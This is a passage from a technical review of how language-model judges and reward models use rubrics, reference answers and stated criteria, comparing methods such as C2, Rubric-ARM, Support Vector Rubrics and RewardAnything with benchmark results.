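| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

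Without a rubric, two judges do clearly worse than guessing, presumably because the team selected misleading pairs. Having each judge write its own rubric adds 19 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but at most 6.5 for the others. Replacing that rubric with a human-written one adds another 22 to 28 points for every judge.

The small benefit of self-written rubrics may come from writing out reasoning rather than from the rubrics, since the judges without a rubric had to answer without doing so. *Support Vector Rubrics*, from June 2026, used the same test pairs but asked the judges without a rubric to reason thoroughly first. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini then scored 56.1 instead of 40.2, above the 51.8 it scored with its own rubrics. GPT-5.4, a newer model, scored 61.1 without a rubric and 60.3 with its own.

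The gap between human and self-written rubrics is more robust. Support Vector Rubrics also reports a 24-point gap with GPT-OSS-120B. The gap must be smaller on ordinary pairs, where judges make fewer mistakes. On three general benchmarks, including RewardBench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0 without a rubric and 78.5 with its own rubrics, so human rubrics could beat its own by at most 21.5 points.

#### What the generated criteria miss

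To find out why self-written rubrics do worse, *RubricBench* matched the criteria from five generation methods against the human ones. CheckEval had the best coverage, recovering 53.8% of the human criteria, but 68.7% of the 14.6 criteria it produced per prompt matched no human criterion. RocketEval produced only 4.4 per prompt, but it recovered just 35.4% of the human criteria, and 54.1% of its own had no match. *RubricBench* calls unmatched criteria "hallucinations", which seems too strong, because a criterion can be useful even if the annotators didn't think of it.

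In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. One response asks for the rate, and the other assumes 3% and calculates a total. The human rubric requires the response to identify the missing information, avoid guessing and request clarification. The model's rubric covers the calculation instead, so the judge prefers the response that guesses. A similar problem appears in safety questions, where Gemini 3 Flash judged 25.3% of pairs correctly with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human ones, which state when a response should refuse.

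Generating more rubrics doesn't fix this. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per prompt instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, and 85.3% with eight.

Even with human-written rubrics, most of the judges get about one pair in six wrong. Some of these errors occur when a judge reads the rubric correctly but doesn't follow it. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that response B supplied only a fragment, but chose B anyway because its explanation was better.

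### When a rubric helps and when it misleads

Human and self-written rubrics differ in many ways. Kawabata and Sugawara compared good and bad rubrics from the same writer. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges with GRPO, one based on Tulu 3 and the other on Qwen3, and tested them on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench. Adding a rubric written by the untrained version of the same model usually had little effect on the probability the judge gave to the correct response.

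They then sampled five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 rate each from 1 to 5. For 300 pairs, the sample contained at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and at least one bad one (rated 1 or 2). The judges' accuracy on those pairs was:

| Rubric | Tulu 3 judge | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Good | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Bad | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The judges clearly respond to rubrics, since replacing a bad one with a good one adds 19 points for the Tulu 3 judge and 25 for the Qwen3 judge. But on average, the gains from good rubrics and the losses from bad ones roughly cancel out, which fits the weak results for self-written rubrics on RubricBench.

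However, the ratings are partly circular. GPT-5 saw both responses and was instructed to give low ratings to rubrics that would lead to a wrong judgement, so it had to decide for itself which response was better. A "good" rubric may therefore be one that favours the response GPT-5 preferred, and GPT-5 is a much stronger judge than either of the models in the test.

The same problem affects rubrics from stronger models. Kawabata and Sugawara gave their judges rubrics from Qwen3-32B, which is four times their size. Across four benchmarks, the Tulu 3 judge's average rose from 55.0 to 70.4, and the Qwen3 judge's rose from 74.7 to 78.4. Qwen3-32B was given both responses when it wrote the rubrics, so its criteria could have conveyed which response was better, and the weaker judge had more to gain from that.

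### Training a model to write better rubrics

If rubric quality matters this much, developers need a way to recognise good rubrics without paying people to write or rate them. They can use preference data, because a good rubric should lead a judge to choose the response labelled as better.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this idea as a filter. They give a language model a prompt, the responses and the order of preference, and it writes criteria that explain the preference. Some criteria are hard rules, meaning explicit requirements such as a length limit, and others are principles, meaning general qualities such as originality. The same model then judges the responses with the rubric. If its verdict on a pair doesn't match the label, they discard the rubric for that pair. *CDRRM* (2026) applies the same kind of filter.

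Liu and colleagues then trained one 8-billion-parameter model to write these rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them, and called the pair Rubric-RM. In one test, a user wanted a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other reasoning judges chose the longer response, which broke the limit. Rubric-RM listed the limit as a hard rule and chose correctly. It averaged 70.1 over ten sets of test pairs, compared with 57.7 for the base model without this training when prompted to write a rubric and then judge. Since training changed both the writer and the judge, the 12.4-point gain doesn't measure improvement in the rubrics alone.

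The filter also lets useless rubrics through. If a judge gets 80% of pairs right without a rubric, a rubric with no effect will pass about 80% of the time. And because the writer knows which response was preferred, it can get a rubric through by listing features that response happens to have.

#### C2: a judge that can reject a rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara measure whether a rubric changes anything. They start with the judge's margin on a pair:

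```
margin = log(probability of the correct response)
         - log(probability of the wrong response)
```

A positive margin means the judge favours the correct response. The margin is calculated without a rubric and then with each of 16 sampled rubrics. A rubric counts as helpful if the margin with it is positive and larger than the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if the margin with it is negative and smaller.

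For example, if the judge gives the correct response a probability of 60% without a rubric, the margin is 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 80% gives a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One that lowers it to 30% gives -0.85 and is misleading. One that lowers it to 55% gives 0.20 and is neither, because the judge still favours the correct response.

For each pair, they keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric and use them to train two models:

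- The rubric writer learns by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Here it makes rubrics like the helpful one more likely than rubrics like the misleading one.
- The judge learns by GRPO to label the rubric as helpful or misleading before it gives its verdict. The verdict accounts for 60% of the reward, the label for 30% and correct formatting for 10%.

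In use, if the judge labels a rubric as misleading, the system discards the rubric and the judge starts again without one.

C2 outperformed a judge trained by GRPO on the same preferences without rubrics, raising the four-benchmark average from 55.0 to 58.3 for Tulu 3 and from 74.7 to 78.5 for Qwen3. C2 generates about 2.5 times as much text, but that doesn't seem to explain the gain, because it stayed about 2 to 3 points ahead on RewardBench when the judge without rubrics took a majority vote over 2.5 times as many runs.

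A judge's ability to reject rubrics helps most when many of them are bad. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary Qwen3 judge fell from 73% to 52%, while C2 fell only from 76% to 70%. Training the judge also helped more than training the rubric writer. The Qwen3 version of C2 lost an average of 2.3 points across three benchmarks without the trained judge, and 1.5 without the trained writer. But a judge that may overrule its rubric is less suitable for users who want it to apply their own unusual criteria.

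#### Rubric-ARM: alternating between writer and judge

C2 sorts its rubrics once, before training. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, let the writer and the judge improve in turns. Their system, Rubric-ARM, dates from February 2026 and works as follows:

1. The writer and the judge, both 8-billion-parameter models, first imitate existing rubrics and judgements.
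2. The developers freeze the writer, which supplies one rubric per prompt, and train the judge by GRPO. The judge earns a reward for a verdict that matches the label, plus a bonus for addressing every criterion.
3. They freeze the judge and train the writer by GRPO. The writer produces several rubrics for a prompt, the judge gives one verdict with each, and a rubric earns 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise.
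4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on new data.

This avoids one weakness of the OpenRubrics filter. Under GRPO, a group of rubrics that all lead to the same verdict gives no training signal, so the writer learns only from cases where its choice of rubric affects the verdict.

The judge trains first because an unreliable judge would reward rubrics almost at random. With the order reversed, the average over the same ten sets of test pairs fell from 74.8 to 72.4. About 70% of that drop came from one set, which tests precise instructions, and on HelpSteer3 the reversed order did slightly better. So the evidence that the order matters in general is fairly weak.

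Rubric-ARM scored 74.8, well above Rubric-RM's 70.1, but it did not do as well on harder pairs. *Support Vector Rubrics* measured its accuracy on RubricBench at only 48.6%. To test whether Rubric-ARM's small judge explained the low score, the paper gave its rubrics to GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 52.0 with them, 55.2 with no rubric and 59.0 with rubrics it wrote itself. Rubric-ARM's rubric writer may have learned what helps one particular judge on ordinary pairs, since that was all its reward measured.

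### A learned bank of criteria

*Support Vector Rubrics* learns a bank of about 1,000 reusable criteria and selects a few of them for each prompt, instead of writing a new rubric each time. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between two categories depends on the examples closest to it.

The bank starts with preference pairs from HelpSteer3. GPT-OSS-120B compares the two responses in each pair and generates criteria that the preferred one meets better. The team merges near-duplicates. A judge then applies the criteria to both responses. On each criterion, the preferred response scores +1 if only it passes, -1 if only the other passes, and 0 if both pass or both fail. The judge also picks the better response on that criterion, which adds or subtracts 0.25.

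Training sets two numbers for each criterion. One is its relevance to the prompt, which a small network predicts from the prompt's words. The other is its general importance, which is the same for every prompt. Together they give a margin between the responses:

```
margin = sum over criteria of (relevance * importance * judgement)

loss   = log(1 + exp(-margin))
```

Suppose three criteria have combined weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Only the preferred response passes the first, which gives a judgement of 1.25. Both responses pass the other two, but the preferred response is slightly worse on the second (-0.25) and slightly better on the third (0.25). The margin is the weighted sum of these judgements, 0.75 - 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.70, and the loss is 0.40. This is the Bradley-Terry loss used for scalar reward models, with the margin in place of the difference between two scores. An additional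 term in the loss discourages the network from selecting criteria with nearly the same meaning.

After each round of training, the team looks for response pairs that the criteria bank still judges wrongly or gets right only narrowly. GPT-OSS-120B writes new responses to these prompts that look plausible but are worse than the preferred one, then proposes criteria that would tell them apart. The team removes criteria that have little weight, are rarely relevant or repeat others. After three rounds, the bank is fixed. To judge a new pair, the system selects six criteria based on the prompt alone, and the weighted sum determines the verdict.

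The team trained the bank once with GPT-OSS-120B and then used it with five judges on RubricBench:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Learned bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 | 82.8 |
| Average | 57.4 | 57.3 | 80.6 |

With GPT-OSS-120B, the bank almost matches the 83.1 that the same judge reaches with human rubrics.

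#### What the comparison holds equal

Each row uses the same judge and the same test pairs, and both kinds of rubric depend only on the prompt. But the bank learned from about 36,600 labelled pairs, while the other two columns involve no training for this task. Those pairs also come from HelpSteer3, one of RubricBench's own sources. The team removed the 4.86% of examples that overlapped with the test sets, but the rest probably still resemble part of the test in their prompts and annotator preferences. The comparison doesn't include a scalar model trained on the same pairs, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the data.

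Another difference is that a judge with its own rubric picks the overall winner itself, while the bank's verdict is calculated with learned weights. Giving all six criteria equal weight lowered accuracy from 82.8 to 64.3, only 5.3 points above the judge's own rubrics. Using only the highest-weighted criterion gave 81.5. So the bank seems to have learned mainly which criterion is likely to decide the comparison. The people who wrote the human rubrics did not rank their criteria this way.

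The bank and the human rubrics have similar accuracy, but their verdicts differ on 307 of the 1,147 pairs, and each is right on about half of those. This is another reason not to treat every criterion without a human match as a mistake. But the bank has clear gaps. Of its 159 criteria for code, 118 are about format, and it has few criteria for whether a response did the task at all. When a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the bank ranked a neat list of suggestions above the rewritten text. It also has only 33 criteria on safety, where it scores 83.8 and human rubrics score 92.5.

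### When the official answer is enough

These results all concern criteria, but *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, August 2026) found that criteria made no measurable difference once the judges had the official answer.

Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from physics to English. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, extracted the official answers and marking criteria from the published documents. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote six sets of answers. The same six configurations then graded all six sets, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. The blank sheet always got zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

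Which judge did the grading hardly mattered. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges for 0.2%. More expensive judges gave almost the same scores. To find out why, Lin removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and measured the judges' agreement with an intraclass correlation:

```
ICC = variance between answers
      / (variance between answers + variance between judges + remaining variance)
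```

| What the judge receives | Agreement (ICC) |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and point levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the criteria and point levels, scores rose by only 0.016 of full marks. When the official answer was missing too, they rose by 0.074, and the judges were less able to separate good answers from weak ones. The spread of scores shrank to about a third on questions that judges could only check against the official answer, but it did not shrink on a maths question and a civics question where they could work out the answer themselves.

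An ICC can also be low because the answers are similar in quality. Suppose judges' scores for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The ICC is 0.95 if the answers' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, but only 0.43 if that standard deviation is 0.043, even though the judges disagree by the same amount in both cases. Lin found this pattern in the six questions that had no published criteria, most of them essays or translations.

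In the experiment, judges never receive the criteria without the official answer, so the results show that criteria add little to an official answer, but not that they are of little use on their own. RubricBench comes closer to testing criteria alone. Its human rubrics contain criteria but no reference answer, and they make a large difference.

The evidence is also limited because only five of the 12 questions separated the writers well. Three of the 12 are writing tasks for which the exam board publishes no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with nothing to grade against. On the essays, the six writers' scores stayed within 0.04 of each other under every condition, so the experiment can't show whether criteria help with grading prose. No human examiner marked the answers, so a high ICC shows only that the judges agree. Their agreement would still be high if an official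 answer led all of them to reject a valid alternative.

Lin's result is most plausible for questions with a definite answer, such as a calculation, a short factual explanation or a labelled diagram, because a judge can compare the response with the official answer and work out what deserves partial credit. The result can't extend to requests that have no official answer, and it probably doesn't apply to requests with many good answers. For instance, a judge given an example story couldn't tell from it which features another story needs to share.

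## What counts as an unseen evaluation task, and how judges do on one

Lin's exam questions may have been new to the judges, but comparing an answer with an official one is a familiar task. Researchers often say that a judge generalises when it does well on a benchmark outside its training data. How much that means depends on what is new about the benchmark. Suppose a judge has learned from pairs of chat responses with labels for overall helpfulness. A test can differ from this training in five ways:

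- New items: other chat prompts and responses, with the same kind of label.
- New subject areas: answers to questions about medicine or contract law.
- New formats or scales: one summary to score from 1 to 10, instead of a pair to choose from.
- New criteria: how well an essay deals with counterarguments.
- Reversed criteria: the shortest adequate answer wins, although annotators usually prefer longer ones.

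A single test can be new in several of these ways. Reversing a criterion gives the clearest evidence of whether a judge applies it at all. Suppose a new criterion favours the same response as ordinary preference in 75% of pairs. A judge that ignores the criterion and predicts ordinary preference perfectly scores 75%, which looks like decent generalisation. If the developer reverses the criterion, the same judge scores 25%.

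Most published tests involve only new items or new subject areas. For example, Chen and colleagues trained RM-R1 on general preference pairs plus some on maths and code. They tested it on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, where the judge again picks the better response to much the same kinds of request.

A judge can do well on such a benchmark for at least three reasons. The benchmark may resemble the training data because both draw on the same sources. The underlying language model may have been able to do the task before anyone trained it as a judge. Or the judge may be applying the stated criterion. Only this last ability would help it with a new criterion written by a user.

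### Shared sources and "unseen" rubrics

Reasoning judges share much of their training data. R3 and RM-R1 both learned from the Skywork preference pairs and the Math-Step-DPO-10K maths pairs. So did BR-RM, a later judge from *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The overlap extends to scalar models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or had highly similar training data. They also found, across 31 open models, that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably raise scores on newer benchmarks. Models can apparently get better at the kind of item in RewardBench without getting better at judging in general.

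Anugraha and colleagues make the stronger claim that every test example for R3 requires generalisation to an unseen rubric or prompt, because rubrics belong to individual examples and do not overlap between training and test. They say this also leaves no test examples with seen rubrics for comparison. Without that comparison, their results can't show whether R3 is less accurate on new rubrics, or by how much.

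A rubric can also be new only in its wording. R3's training on pairs used templates in three wordings, and a fourth way to ask for the more helpful and correct response is hardly a new criterion. R3's training data also includes examples from FeedbackCollection, the training set for Prometheus, with their original rubrics. Half of FeedbackBench reuses rubrics from FeedbackCollection, so if R3's sample contained enough of those rubrics, the team could have compared R3's scores on that half with its scores on the other.

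### Reasoning judges against scalar models

In May 2025, reasoning judges seemed to have overtaken scalar models, though only on some benchmarks. The table compares the RM-R1 model with the highest average (32 billion parameters, built on a Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1) with the best scalar model in Chen and colleagues' comparison, INF-ORM, and with two later models:

| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
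|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| RM-R1, 32B | Reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 |
| BR-RM, 14B | Reasoning | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.4 |

RM-R1's advantage over INF-ORM came entirely from RM-Bench, where it did especially well on maths (91.8) and code (74.1). Chen and colleagues report that the previous best results were 73 on maths and 63 on code.

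The lead lasted about two months. In July 2025, Liu and colleagues released Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar models trained only with the Bradley-Terry loss. The 8-billion-parameter version in the table beat RM-R1 on all three benchmarks. It led even on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response looks better, by 86.5 to 76.7.

The improvement seems to come mainly from data. Skywork-Reward-V2 learned from 26 million preference pairs, about 360 times as many as RM-R1 used. Liu and colleagues started with human annotators, who could use search engines and run code but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, and the team focused on the kinds of pairs its current reward model got wrong. In a test of one round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by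 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3.

So the result shows how well a scalar model can do with much more data, but not which design does better with equal data. It is also hard to know how new a public benchmark is to a model that learned from more than 40 public sources. The base model matters too. With the same training data, the version built on Qwen3-8B scored 82.6 on RM-Bench, 10 points below the version built on the older Llama 3.1 8B.

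Later reasoning judges have not closed the gap on these three benchmarks. BR-RM first picks a few of nine quality dimensions, such as factual accuracy, and then rereads the responses focusing on those. Its larger version scores higher than RM-R1 but well below Skywork-Reward-V2, which Jiao and colleagues cite but leave out of their main comparison. BR-RM is also slow, taking 15.9 seconds per comparison on two H100 graphics processors, while INF-ORM, a scalar model five times its size, takes 0.25 seconds.

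Reasoning models still led on JudgeBench, which has difficult questions with one right answer. OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort scored 86.2, compared with 80.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2. It led by 14 points on reasoning questions and 21 on code, but was 9 points behind on general knowledge. This would make sense if reasoning helps a judge work out an answer but can't supply missing facts.

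Small differences between scores reported by different teams mean little. Liu and colleagues report 75.4 for INF-ORM on RM-Bench, while Chen and colleagues report 70.9.

### New subject areas

A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model on the same base and the same problems. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, did this for verifiers, which are reward models that judge whether a solution is correct. They trained four kinds:

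- A scalar outcome model gives the whole solution one score.
- A scalar process model scores each step, and the lowest step score becomes the score of the solution.
- A generative outcome model writes a rationale about the whole solution and then answers yes or no.
- A generative process model writes a verdict on each step and stops at the first mistake.

The main training data came from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subject areas. Each verifier then had to pick the best of several solutions to a new question.

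In maths, the results matched earlier findings that generative models beat scalar ones and that, among scalar models, scoring each step beats scoring the whole solution. Across the 14 subjects, the two scalar models did about equally well, the generative process model did worst, and the generative outcome model did best overall, with no notable weakness in any subject. The generative outcome model also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a medical and a legal benchmark, both generative models clearly beat the scalar ones.

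Step-by-step scoring is less reliable on long solutions because the scorer can make a mistake at every step. If a process model wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, it accepts a flawless 10-step solution 60% of the time and a flawless 30-step solution only 21% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how errors vary and correlate, that a process model's expected squared error (on a logarithmic scale) grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. An outcome model's error stays below a limit that does not depend on length.

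Some solutions also contain a mistake that the writer later corrects. These made up 15.3% of the cases in a maths test set with human labels for each step, and process models did particularly badly on them. The generative process model was at a further disadvantage because the team kept a training rationale only if its step verdicts matched the labels. This removed many of the long solutions and left 94,156 rationales, compared with 171,780 for the outcome model.

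These results are good evidence that findings from maths don't automatically carry over to other subjects, but weaker evidence that writing a rationale is what helps. The generative verifiers were trained to imitate rationales from QwQ-32B, a larger and stronger reasoning model, which gave them information that the scalar verifiers, trained only on labels, didn't have. None of the verifiers was trained with reinforcement learning, and every question had an answer key. Medicine and law weren't entirely new subjects either, since MMLU-Pro includes questions on health and law.

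Lee and colleagues also trained verifiers on one subject at a time. The scalar models did much worse than versions trained on all 14 subjects, while the generative ones did only slightly worse and sometimes better. This suggests that generative models need fewer training examples. The experiment doesn't measure transfer to an unseen subject, because they tested each verifier on the subject it was trained on.

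### New formats and scales

Some judges can't be tested in a new format. RM-R1 and BR-RM only compare pairs, so they can't score a single summary. Anugraha and colleagues tested R3 and other judges in all three formats, so their results are the most useful here. The table includes FeedbackBench (scores from 1 to 5, measured by Kendall's tau), RM-Bench (pairs) and two true-or-false tasks: whether a summary from the XSUM dataset is faithful to its source, and whether an answer to a reasoning question from BIG-Bench Hard is correct.

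| Judge | FeedbackBench | RM-Bench | XSUM | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.79 | 55.0 | 60.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.66 | 58.9 | 57.3 | 59.9 |
| R3 on Qwen2.5-7B | 0.70 | 75.2 | 67.5 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 0.67 | 81.5 | 70.2 | 91.8 |
| R3 on Qwen3-14B | 0.72 | 84.0 | 68.5 | 92.1 |
| o4-mini | 0.65 | 86.2 | 69.1 | 93.2 |

("Untrained" means without training as a judge.)

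Prometheus 2 has the highest correlation on FeedbackBench of any judge in the comparison, but it is only 4 or 5 points better than guessing on RM-Bench and BIG-Bench Hard. Anugraha and colleagues conclude that it is highly specialised. That seems right, since FeedbackBench comes from the same source as Prometheus 2's training data and has labels from GPT-4. OpenAI's o4-mini does far better on RM-Bench but has one of the lower correlations on FeedbackBench. A high score on FeedbackBench therefore probably reflects familiarity with how GPT-4 scores more than skill at applying rubrics.

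Specialisation does not fully explain Prometheus 2's weakness on new tasks, part of which may come from a weak base model. Prometheus 2 dates from May 2024, and an untrained Qwen2.5 model of the same size scores only 58.9 on RM-Bench.

The base model also accounts for much of R3's success. Training added 16 points on RM-Bench to Qwen2.5-7B, but only 2.5 to Qwen3-14B, which already beat the 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model built on Qwen2.5 (76.1) before training. On XSUM, training made all three Qwen3 models worse, by 9.2 points for the smallest, 6.7 for the middle and 1.7 for the largest. Every R3 model still beats DeepSeek-R1 and Prometheus 2 on this task, as Anugraha and colleagues stress, but the untrained Qwen3 models beat both by more.

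### New criteria

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, set out to train a judge that follows any criterion stated in plain language. They call such a criterion a principle. An example is "Favor responses using clear, concise language without any jargons." To test whether a judge can follow principles it has not seen, they built a benchmark called RABench:

1. The team wrote 200 principles by hand, covering content, structure, tone, logic and style. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for the test.
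2. They combined the 50 test principles with prompts from RewardBench. Ten language models responded to each combination, all under instructions to follow the principle.
3. Four language models, including GPT-4.1, each scored and ranked the responses. An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking in which enough of the four models, such as three, supported the order of every pair.
4. Two people checked each ranking, and the team kept it only if both accepted it.

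This left 1,002 rankings, which contain 31,806 pairs. Ten responses form 45 pairs, but the average ranking has only about 32, so the algorithm seems to have removed many of the comparisons on which the models disagreed. RABench is therefore probably easier than a benchmark that applied the same principles to every response.

RewardAnything is a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained by GRPO on about 4,000 lists of responses. It put 81.9% of RABench's pairs in the right order, compared with 71.3% for the same model before this training. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it had helped produce the labels. Three scalar models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%.

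Yu and colleagues trained and tested a version of RewardAnything without showing it any principles. It still scored 67.4%, keeping more than half of the full judge's advantage over guessing, probably because a stronger language model tends to write the better response whatever the principle is. The full judge scored 14.5 points higher, which is good evidence that it uses the principles. However, the same people wrote the training and test principles, in the same five categories, and produced both sets of labels in much the same way.

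Another version learned by imitation instead of GRPO and scored 62.3%, worse than the untrained model. Yu and colleagues think imitation led it to memorise. But their training examples contain scores and rankings without reasoning, so this version probably had no rationales to copy. R3 learned by imitating complete reasoning traces and did not get worse in this way.

#### Telling a judge what to ignore

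A stated criterion can also help on an ordinary benchmark. Yu and colleagues tested RewardAnything on RM-Bench with a principle that put factual accuracy above style and length. RewardAnything scored 84.4 on the hard comparisons, compared with 76.7 for the best RM-R1 model. But the RM-R1 results are identical to those Chen and colleagues had published, so RM-R1 probably did not receive this principle. The principle is meant to prevent the mistake that the hard comparisons test for, which is favoring style or length over accuracy.

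Even an untrained judge seems to benefit from the warning. With it, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 on the hard comparisons, compared with 63.5 in R3's results, which used a different prompt.

RewardAnything's overall lead is less certain. Yu and colleagues report overall scores of 86.4 for RewardAnything and 83.9 for RM-R1. The 86.4 is the average of RewardAnything's scores at three difficulty levels, but its scores in the four subject areas average only 83.1. For RM-R1, both averages are 83.9.

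#### New rubrics, new essays

RABench's labels come from language models, whereas *When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for 500 argumentative essays by American school students. Each essay has a label on a five-level scale for each of six rubrics, two for each of three critical-thinking skills. For example, one rubric covers the use of counterarguments and another covers drawing conclusions.

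The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the four rubrics for two skills and tested it on the two rubrics for the third, then repeated this for the other skills. In one condition, the test essays were also new to the model. In another, the training data included those essays, with human labels under the four training rubrics.

Their main measure is macro F1. For each level, F1 combines how often the judge is correct when it assigns that level with the share of that level's true cases it finds. Macro F1 is the average over the five levels, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the most common one.

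| Judge | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted only | 0.372 | 0.222 | 0.251 |
| Llama, trained, new rubrics and new essays | 0.399 | 0.353 | 0.346 |
| Llama, trained, new rubrics but familiar essays | 0.470 | 0.431 | 0.412 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 0.532 | 0.450 | 0.476 |

Training on some rubrics clearly helps a judge with others, but seeing the same essays in training adds another 7.8 points of macro F1. That extra gain may come mostly from correlations between an essay's labels, rather than from a better ability to apply rubrics. A student who handles evidence well probably also draws sound conclusions, so a judge trained on an essay's labels under four rubrics can make a good guess about the fifth. A study that uses the same texts in training and testing could therefore overstate how well a judge applies new criteria.

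Kumar and colleagues tested only unfamiliar rubrics, so their results, like R3's, don't show how much less accurate a judge is on a new rubric than on a familiar one. To test whether the judge needs the rubric, they removed the description of what earns each level and kept only the rubric's name and a one-line definition. Alpha fell from 0.346 to 0.007, about what chance would give.

This effect is much larger than the one on RABench, perhaps because the levels are hard to guess. One essay cited no sources, so its correct level for synthesising sources was "Not Applicable". The trained judge gave it the second-highest level because it counted the essay's own examples, such as the Mona Lisa, as sources.

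Kumar and colleagues reduced errors like this by training the judge to rate six general traits of the essay, such as how much evidence it contains, along with the rubric level. On new rubrics and new essays, this raised macro F1 from 0.353 to 0.403, and the judge rated the Mona Lisa essay correctly. The training did not help with familiar essays.

Even GPT-5 agreed only moderately with the human labels. The test also has only about 100 essays, so the 1.9-point difference between GPT-5 and the best trained judge could easily be due to chance.

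### Criteria and answers that conflict with the judge

RABench does not show how reversing a criterion affects the verdict, because the ten language models wrote new responses for every principle. A direct test would keep the same responses, reverse the principle and count how often the verdict changes. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment in *Judging Against the Reference*, but with reference answers instead of criteria.

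One test used questions from four public datasets, with the correct reference answer replaced by a wrong one. For a question about a goalkeeper, the new reference might be someone who has never played football. Judges had to say whether a candidate answer was correct according to the reference. For each question, one candidate matched the reference and one did not.

A judge that follows the reference scores 100% whether or not the reference is true. With a false reference, a judge that relies on its own knowledge accepts the true answer, rejects the one that matches the reference and scores 0%. A judge that rejects everything scores 50%. The table shows accuracy with original and swapped references on NQ-Open, a set of general knowledge questions, and SciQ, a set of science questions:

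| Judge | NQ-Open, original | NQ-Open, swapped | SciQ, original | SciQ, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6 | 64.2 | 96.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.5 | 69.7 | 98.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 98.7 | 91.5 | 99.0 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 97.6 | 95.3 |

The judges' most common mistake was rejecting a candidate that matched the false reference. Their accuracy hardly changed when the swapped reference was the answer they would have given themselves, so they were able to do the task. Their accuracy also fell less when the false reference was plausible. In that case, Qwen3-30B lost 5.8 points on NQ-Open instead of 28.9.

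Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of current judges that larger models do not overcome. Their results support this for models that answer without extended reasoning, and asking such models to reason step by step did not solve the problem. But GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the ordinary one. By late 2026, the problem may have largely disappeared from the strongest models while remaining in the smaller ones that developers often use as reward models.

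A judge that overrules the reference answer can be useful if the reference is wrong. Overruling it is harmful if the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date, or if a company wants its chatbot judged by a refund policy that differs from the usual one.

The experiment used only general models with a prompt as its 13 judges, so it doesn't show whether training a model as a judge reduces or worsens the problem. Methods that teach a judge to solve the question first, as in RM-R1, or to reject some rubrics, as in C2, could worsen it.

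## Whether reasoning at test time improves the score

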